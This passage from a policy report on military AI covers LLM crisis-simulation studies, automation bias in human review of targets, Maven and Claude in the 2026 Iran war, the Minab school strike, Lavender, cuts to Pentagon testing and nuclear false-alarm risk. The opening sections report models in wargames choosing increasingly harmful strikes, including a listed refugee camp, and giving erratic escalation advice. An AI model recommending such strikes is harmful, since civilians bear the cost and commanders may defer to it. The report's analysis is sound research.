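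Drinkall also estimated civilian harm by giving each type of target a casualty figure based on three real attacks. The average for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, rose from 16.5 casualties in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall says these figures are too rough to predict real deaths, but they can show that the models' choices became more harmful as the fighting went on.

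The test named a refugee camp as a possible target, which no lawful target list would do. This makes the models' failures more striking, because the target was unambiguous, but it also makes the test less realistic. Developers could block such options with a simple filter, but it would not prevent the more likely mistake, in which the data lists a hospital as a barracks.

### What simulations can show about real advice

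A simulation can show that a model is capable of a certain mistake. If a model bombs a hospital in one game, its training has not ruled that out, even if the simulated crisis is unrealistic. Simulations can also compare models under identical conditions and show how much their answers depend on chance, wording or the country concerned. A buyer should have this information before choosing a model for planning.

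Tests in which models choose from a fixed list of options cannot show how likely a real planning system is to recommend a nuclear threat, because that depends on the crises it meets and the options it has. The fixed list also distorts the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers on escalation and 39 per cent of the others. Most of the alternatives they gave were versions of the listed options with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A real adviser would normally be free to suggest such an alternative or ask for more information.

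A military system will also have its own instructions, documents and checks, and may behave quite differently from the model inside it, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system. Some researchers do not aim to predict what governments will do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs (2026)* disclaims any direct match between the behaviour of models and that of human leaders or states.

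The biggest omission in these crisis experiments is a human commander. The model's choice was final in all of them, whereas most doctrines have the model advise a person who then decides. A sensible commander might reject every reckless suggestion, in which case the escalation rates would overstate the danger. But a confident recommendation might also sway a commander who would otherwise have waited.

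The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company but behaved very differently in Rivera's games, so results for one model are a poor guide to how its successor will behave. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models in his games soon, and in August 2026 Jensen and colleagues were still reporting on GPT-5.2, which Payne had already tested by February. The finding that models give inconsistent advice has held up better than most, since researchers found it in the models of 2024 and again in those of 2026, but the next models may not be equally inconsistent.

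Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts, and software could run them on a new model well within the 30 days that Hegseth allows for fielding it. Repeating a comparison like Lamparth's for every release would be much harder, because it would require gathering 214 experts. From the quick tests, a force can learn whether a new model is more erratic or more aggressive than the old one, but not whether its advice is good.

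## Human review at machine speed

The United States, NATO, China and Russia all give people a role in supervising military AI. But a person who approves a machine's recommendations makes strikes safer only by catching its mistakes. Catching them takes time, a willingness to doubt the machine and, often, information it lacks.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the share of recommendations that are wrong and still win approval:

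errors that get through = machine error rate × (1 − share caught by reviewers)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 20 wrong targets through, or 2 per cent of the total. If rushing means they catch only 30 per cent, 70 get through.

Better software may not help as much as the formula suggests, because reviewers may check its output less carefully. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make them doubt it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research that found more errors of this kind when software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an upgrade cuts the machine's error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but reviewers who used to catch 60 per cent of errors now catch 20 per cent,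 the rate of uncaught errors stays at 4 per cent.

The share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on what they can see. If the software takes a building's label from a database and the reviewer checks it against the same database, the reviewer will catch none of the database's errors, however long the check takes.

The formula does not count good recommendations that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything lets no errors through but also blocks every good recommendation. Psychologists call the habit of rejecting sound machine advice algorithm aversion, and it can also kill people if the rejected advice was a warning.

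### The time available in the Iran campaign

The United States used the Maven Smart System heavily in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single view of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and drafted options for the attack.

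Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026) describes a smaller role in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, scanning and summarising documents. Even a summary can affect a strike, because an officer who reads it instead of the documents may be unable to tell what it left out.

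A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, which would give the same ten teams about 42 minutes per strike. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a pace of 5,000 targets in a day from Manson's history of Maven. At that pace, ten teams would have less than three minutes per target.

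Fourteen minutes is long enough to read a file and look at a picture, but probably too short to order a new satellite image, compare it with old ones and search public sources for signs of civilians. If those checks took two hours per target, reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would require 84 teams working without a break.

These figures are averages, not measurements of actual review time. The number of review teams is not public, and much of the work took place before the war. Albergotti reports that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets built up over decades, that military lawyers examine it, and that reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This preparation eases the time pressure for fixed targets if the old information is still true, but it does little for a mobile launcher that appeared an hour ago.

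The Pentagon has published more about Maven's speed than about its reviewers. In May, Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress of a fourfold increase in users and faster targeting. That increase doesn't show whether users caught more errors or fewer. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

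### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

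People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. At the bottom of the index, people who received AI advice had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. This rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested made them only about two percentage points more likely to change their answer.

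If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more than they would with no introduction. This matters for a force that is giving commercial models to three million people. But the effect is small, and few participants are at the top of the index, since only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The main measure also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. It therefore measures reliance on AI, which is automation bias only when people should have known better.

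Kahn and colleagues distinguished good reliance on AI from bad when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public did so 9.0 per cent of the time. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after allowing for other differences.

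The cadets' result implies that reviewers catch about 92 per cent of errors, which under the formula reduces a machine error rate of 10 per cent to 0.8 per cent. This is the most encouraging evidence available for human review. The cadets also seem to have paid attention to evidence of reliability, since they were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser was well tested.

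However, the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the same trials, about 11 times as often as they followed wrong advice. Overall, they changed their minds about half as often as the public. Someone who never changes their mind cannot show automation bias in this test, so stubbornness may explain part of the cadets' good result. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

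The order of events probably matters more than who took part. In both experiments, people made up their own minds before they saw the AI's answer, whereas an officer working through a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first and has to find a reason to disagree. The experiments therefore tested a safer procedure than the one many targeting systems use. A force could copy it by hiding the software's label until the reviewer had recorded a judgement, but reviews would take longer.

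The cadets were students earning a small course credit, not officers in a war. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests of serving officers at later stages of their careers. Language models may pose a different problem. Kane and Chaudhry think fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer too much, though they also expect troops to bypass a model whose failures nobody has studied.

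### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known fatal accidents involving trust in military automation predate modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software tracks and classifies objects, and crews can let it run largely by itself. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

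Investigators and researchers have blamed different causes. The British inquiry considered a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, along with the Patriot's classification rules and the crew's training. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, put more weight on an army culture of trusting the system without question. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because standard practice favoured the automatic settings.

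These explanations are compatible. The software made the first error, and the crew had little time and little independent information to catch it. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their radar. A human had the authority to stop the Tornado engagement and so was formally in control, but the aircraft was still shot down.

The opposite mistake had killed far more people in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule telling crews to distrust the system might have helped in 2003, but it would not have prevented the 1988 shootdown.

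### Lavender in Gaza

Israeli analysts used Lavender, a decision-support system, to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. By their account, the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

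If this account is right, review caught almost none of the serious errors, because checking a target's sex would reveal a woman marked by mistake but not a man with no link to Hamas. At a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked by mistake, and nearly all of them would pass review. These figures count everyone marked, whether or not they were attacked.

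The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

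In their version, automation bias matters less, but errors are still a concern. An analyst who passes a doubtful name because the rules allow a 10 per cent error rate is following policy, so better training would not change the outcome. The army could answer much of the criticism by publishing its review records and the results of its sample, but it does not appear to have done so.

### The school in Minab

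On the first day of the Iran war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a research group in London, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died.

The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had been part of it until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. Officers are supposed to check old data against recent imagery, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had.

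An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the discovery had not reached the people who develop targets. Satellite pictures showed new entrances and a sports field. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, noted that the school had its own website. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, said that its lists of protected sites were known to be out of date and that Hegseth's cuts had stopped the work of updating them.

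Whether AI contributed is still in dispute. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, also blamed the people who compile target lists. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites later press reports in which American officials described outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These accounts could all be true if people failed to keep the data current and reviewers then trusted a target because it appeared in Maven. No public record shows whether that happened.

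The companies have said little that would settle it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A supplier may not know how a customer used its model on a classified network, so his answer is weak evidence either way. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) classifies the strike as an AI incident, but it relies on press articles and acknowledges that Claude's exact use is uncertain.

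The Pentagon has the best evidence and has not released it. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that Central Command has held it since. In late June Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", while Donald Trump said he had not read it and did not think the United States was responsible. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility for the August 2021 Kabul drone strike and gave details in less than a month.

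On the public evidence, the error at Minab came from stale data rather than misrecognition. The label was correct when the building belonged to the base and became wrong when the building changed use. A detector that mistakes a bus for a launcher mislabels a current picture, which is an error developers can measure on test images and reduce with better training. At Minab, even a perfectly accurate detector would have helped only if somebody had run it on a new picture, and calibrated confidence scores would not have helped because nobody doubted the label. Remedies include recording when someone last checked each target and blocking a strike if that check is too old.

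A similar failure occurred without any AI during NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. The CIA supplied wrong data based partly on old maps, planners assumed the agency had verified the site, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. More reviewers would not have prevented the strike if they had all made the same assumption.

Software can still make stale data more dangerous by shortening the time between retrieving an old target file and striking the target. If 1 per cent of a target list is out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 targets from it in a day will hit about ten wrong sites before anyone has examined the first results. A force that strikes 50 a day would hit about one wrong site every two days and might pause to find the cause.

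### Whether AI could reduce civilian harm

Defenders of military AI reply that the alternative, human judgement, has also led to deadly mistakes. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites the American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and a strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

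Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the deaths in Minab, because software can compare satellite pictures in fine detail or find a school's website in seconds. This is plausible. Pierson considers computer vision mature for detecting changes between images, among other tasks, and Albergotti reports that the military can already request such a comparison when a reviewer notices something odd. Software could run it on every target without waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious. But Albergotti goes too far in saying that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because a program that read the same database would have repeated the same label.

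Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. His account is more useful for understanding the problem than a general comparison of human and machine accuracy, because the same image-comparison software could save lives or lead to more deaths, depending on whether a force used it to remove targets from the list or only to add them.

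Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can have horrific accidents and still be safer than human drivers. The comparison is weaker for strikes because AI also changes the number of strikes, as he acknowledges. If AI cut the share of strikes on wrong targets from 2 to 1 per cent but let a force strike 1,000 targets a day instead of 200, wrong strikes would rise from four a day to ten. A faster campaign might still do less harm overall if it ended the war sooner. That has not happened in Iran, where fighting continued in late November, although Central Command's chief had reportedly warned in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

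A fair comparison would begin with an experiment in which officers working alone, officers with AI and the AI alone reviewed the same target files at the pace of a real campaign. Researchers would plant known errors in the files, including misidentified vehicles and schools with old military labels, and count both the wrong targets approved and the valid ones rejected. Each group would need to review about 2,300 independent files to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

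The experiment would show how many errors reviewers catch, but not how a force behaves once it can strike faster. For that, investigators independent of the units involved would have to establish what each strike in a campaign hit and whom it killed. They could then compare the harm, per strike and in total, from similar strikes planned with and without AI. The wars in Iran and Somalia could supply some of these data. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such a comparison for either war.

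## Testing before AI systems are fielded

An officer with a few minutes to check a target relies on testers to have found the software's faults beforehand. American law requires independent testing of the most expensive weapons, but many AI systems fall outside that requirement. The office that oversees this testing lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

### From the developer to the field

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the launcher detector. In developmental testing, the company and government engineers check the design and fix what they can. In operational testing, soldiers use the detector under realistic conditions, and government testers judge whether it helps the soldiers do their job. Weapons also go through live-fire testing, which measures how well they destroy targets and survive attack. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) says operational testing should come before full-rate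 production.

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam. DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major programme cannot enter full-rate production before that report, but a bad report does not stop the purchase.

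The detector could reach troops with much less evidence than this. It would probably cost too little to count as a major programme, so DOT&E would oversee it only if officials considered it important enough. The Army could also buy it through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route outside DOT&E's formal mandate. Directive 3000.09 would generally not apply if the detector only proposed targets. Later versions might get even less scrutiny, especially if the software relied on a commercial model that the Pentagon wanted to deploy within 30 days of its release.

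Testers can also hold a trial but leave out the hardest conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the requirements that the office commonly attached when it approved test plans. A common problem was that plans covered too few environments, omitting the Arctic and the tropics, among other places. These gaps are particularly serious for recognition software, which often fails in snow and jungle.

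The test methods are also still immature. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, by the Pentagon's developmental testers, describes the tools for assessing AI as still emerging. DOT&E issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, but Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive it.

### Cuts to the operational test office

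In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September, according to Military Times.

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The staff cuts therefore do not explain the whole drop. In an August 2026 letter, lawmakers asked Hegseth how much the cuts had contributed to it (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

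Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programmes per authorised post before the cuts to nearly four afterwards. This is a crude measure of workload because not everyone assesses programmes. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. They also lost access for about two months to test data that a contractor managed.

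GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports these staff's view that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not confirm any such case, but that is only mildly reassuring because undocumented faults are hard for auditors to find.

AI may be more likely than older technology to miss testing because much of it is cheap and changes quickly. As of February 2026, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier acquisition efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff worried that the armed services could use the middle-tier route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. The number of these efforts that involve AI is not public.

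The reorganisation also abolished the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its acting head had helped sponsor Freeman and Kerr's research on how to test AI, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). Meanwhile, new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the reports on 17 August. It has archived copies and argues that the removal appears to break laws requiring the Pentagon to publish such reports.

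### What the test office says about AI

The annual report DOT&E issued in March 2026 has no separate chapter on AI or Maven. The office discusses AI mostly as something the Pentagon is not yet equipped to test. It says testers need more expertise in software integration and data analysis to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". It also wants credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems. DOT&E completed a report for Congress on testing the survivability of AI systems, but it does not appear to be public.

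Results for weapons of all kinds provide a baseline. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DOT&E considered the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. These shares were similar to those of the previous nine years, so the cuts had not visibly lowered the quality of testing, though much of the testing took place before the cuts.

The reasons for the poor ratings included a lack of operational testing before early fielding and differences between the tested and fielded versions. Such differences are especially likely in software that changes every month.

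Four of the 11 systems the office could assess were operationally effective, meaning broadly that they could complete their missions. Four were partially effective and three were not effective. In the previous nine years, 53 per cent had been effective. The drop may be due to chance, because if the true rate were 53 per cent, about one in five samples of 11 systems would contain four or fewer effective ones.

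About half of the systems that reach operational testing fall short in some way, so a developer's confidence is a poor substitute for the test. The figures do not show whether AI systems do better or worse than other weapons.

### Responsible AI in ten projects

DOT&E concentrates on weapons and other major systems. For AI more broadly, the Chief Digital and AI Office is supposed to help the armed services and defence agencies apply the Pentagon's ethical principles, including the one on reliability. In October 2026 GAO reported that the office was struggling to do so.

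The main coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department had problems during this gap that they thought collaboration would have helped to solve. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. The division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

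GAO asked ten services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Four had not identified any operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

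Officials acknowledged that projects do not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI closely, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects included software for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage. One explanation, from the Marine Corps, was that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. Another, from the Air Force, was that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

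GAO warned that the ten projects cannot represent all 378, and a project with no matching requirements may still have been thoroughly tested. Hegseth's strategy did not cause these answers, because the survey ended in August 2025, five months before he signed it. The uncertainty about monitoring is the most worrying result, because the "reliable" principle calls for testing throughout a system's life, and without monitoring a unit may not notice that a detector has left its operating envelope. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs.

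### The Army's command network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril and Palantir are among the companies building it. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, signed an internal memo that called for treating the prototype as "very high risk". Any authorised user could see all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several outside applications had serious vulnerabilities.

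The memo dealt with security, so it is not evidence that the network's AI gives wrong answers. But the missing records matter for reliability too. If an officer acts on a bad recommendation that the system has not logged, developers will struggle to find out what went wrong.

Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, as Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that developers had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks but that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

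The Army then tried the network in two divisions for more than a year and tested it again in a large exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Afterward, Army leaders declared it "ready to scale". In September the Army began delivering it to a whole corps, as DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) reported. By then the network combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and the Army had excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

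This history supports giving users prototypes early, since an official found serious faults and developers had time to fix most of them before wider use. It offers less evidence about the network's AI. In *Army leaders*, the service's own account of the July exercise, General Christopher LaNeve said the Army was testing "decision speed at the operational level". The Army does not appear to have published how often the software's recommendations were right.

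### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025, during a U.S. Navy test of autonomous boats off California, one boat stalled and another ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported that the boats came from two rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

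A person familiar with the incidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software had failed in a separate Navy exercise that May, and that sailors had warned of potential loss of life. Anduril responded that failures are a normal part of testing.

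Anduril's defence has some merit, because a trial in which nothing goes wrong may have been too easy, and it is better for boats to collide off California than in a war. The accidents also show why testers need to try whole systems, since parts from different companies can fail together even when each works alone. But the defence depends on whether the boats improve after they fail. The Navy does not appear to have published failure rates from these trials or later ones, so outsiders cannot tell how much the boats have improved.

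### Whether field use can replace testing

Hegseth wants troops to have new weapons sooner, even if more of those weapons have faults. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He also directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its testing requirements. His argument, as in his AI strategy, is that delay leads to deaths and that use in the field is itself a test.

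In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability. But GAO argued in its December audit that testing is often blamed for problems that it only reveals and that unrealistic plans cause. It recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the beginning and test in short, repeated cycles, as leading companies do. This would speed up delivery without losing test evidence, but it requires testers, and Hegseth had cut the office that oversees them.

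Whether to test first depends heavily on how quickly users would notice a fault, and faults in planning software are harder to notice than a drone's misses. Suppose a new guidance system would save five soldiers a month if it works, and testing it would take three months. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has a fault that would kill 100 people before anyone noticed, and the tests would find such a fault four times out of five. The delay would lead to 12 deaths on average (0.8 × 5 × 3), but testing would prevent 16 (0.2 × 0.8 × 100), so the Army should test first. If troops would notice the fault after ten deaths, testing would prevent only 1.6 deaths, and the Army should field the system at once.

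DOT&E has partly accepted Hegseth's argument. It plans to use data from both developers' tests and early versions in the field, and to build diagnostic tools into software so that problems show up sooner. This could work well, since a unit at war may use a system more in a week than testers could in a year.

Early use does not produce good evidence by itself. In ten of the 28 system evaluations DOT&E published for fiscal year 2025, early fielding and early operational tests had not supplied enough data for a full assessment. Field use counts as a test only if someone records what the system recommended, finds out what was really there, and has the authority to withdraw the system if it performs badly.

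### Testing in NATO, China and Russia

NATO's members do most of their testing themselves, and the alliance does not appear to have published results for any AI system. Outsiders also rarely see the results of the tests that Britain requires under JSP 936.

Some companies from NATO countries can also test their products in combat. In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence technology, began inviting foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to test at the front. The companies receive reports on how their weapons performed, but have little commercial reason to publish bad results.

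In February 2022 Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced a regulation on testing military equipment that Xi Jinping had signed. It sets out a sequence similar to the American one, with performance tests, operational tests before equipment enters service and further assessment once units are using it. Xinhua's summary did not mention AI, and some Chinese engineers complain about a lack of common standards, which suggests that the general rules do not settle how to test AI. The PLA does not appear to have published test results for any AI-enabled weapon.

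Russia traditionally puts new weapons through state trials before accepting them into service, but the war in Ukraine has given it a faster alternative. Rubicon, a drone centre that the Defence Ministry set up in 2024, both develops drones and fights with them, so its engineers can learn from combat almost immediately. Russia does not publish the results of such trials or the standard a drone must meet.

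## How overconfidence could lead to escalation

A military that tests its AI poorly may overestimate how well it works. During a war, that mistake harms troops and civilians. Overconfidence in AI could also cause escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Officers could mistake a false alarm for an attack, or a leader could start a war because the AI seems certain to win it. A state could overestimate its rival's AI and strike or arm itself first. Automated systems could react to each other faster than leaders can intervene.

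Nobody appears to have publicly traced an international crisis to an error by a military AI system. The evidence that overconfidence could lead to escalation comes from older machines, from theory and from what experts and officials write.

### A false alarm taken as an attack

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later recalled that the system gave the warning its highest level of reliability. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radars showed no missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile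 exhaust.

The system failed much as the Air Force's target recognition program did in 2021, by giving a wrong answer with high confidence, although it was not AI in the modern sense. It is less clear how close the false alarm came to causing a war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted a report of only five missiles. But the alarm came when Soviet leaders had more reason than usual to expect trouble, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

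AI could now enter the process earlier, by sorting and combining sensor data before any officer sees it. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking sensors and commanders uses AI to help interpret incoming data and includes a planned connection to nuclear command and communications. This would not put AI in charge of a launch, but a president might have to decide based on a picture that software had put together.

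Even a warning system that rarely errs is likely to raise a false alarm if it makes enough assessments. Suppose a system raises one false alarm in 10,000 assessments and makes 1,000 independent assessments a day. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 per cent in a day (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 95 per cent over 30 days.

If an alarm required two sensors with the same error rate and independent errors, a false alarm would occur about once in 270 years. But if the second sensor repeated 1 per cent of the first one's errors, because the same cloud or software fault affected both, a false alarm would occur about every three years.

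Officers would dismiss most of these alarms, as Petrov did, but their judgement depends on the political situation. On a quiet day the chance of a real attack might be one in a million, so an alarm from the single-sensor system would almost certainly be false. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 10 per cent, the same alarm would be about as likely to be true as false, and much harder to ignore, even though the system's accuracy had not changed.

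A false alarm can also do harm without causing a launch. If a government responds by dispersing its mobile launchers, its rival's software may flag the movement as preparation for an attack. In other cases, the incident is real but it is unclear who ordered it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes this concern among experts in a US-China dialogue. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked.

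### A leader who expects to win

War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents them from reaching one. A simple version of his bargaining model shows how overestimating AI could prevent a settlement.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory whose total value is 1. Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning a war and p_B be B's estimate of its own. Let c_A and c_B be the cost of the war to each side, as a share of the territory's value. A expects a war to be worth p_A − c_A, so it will accept any peaceful share at least that large. B will accept any share of at least p_B − c_B. A settlement exists if these two minimum shares add up to no more than the whole territory:

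(p_A − c_A) + (p_B − c_B) ≤ 1

Rearranged, this becomes:

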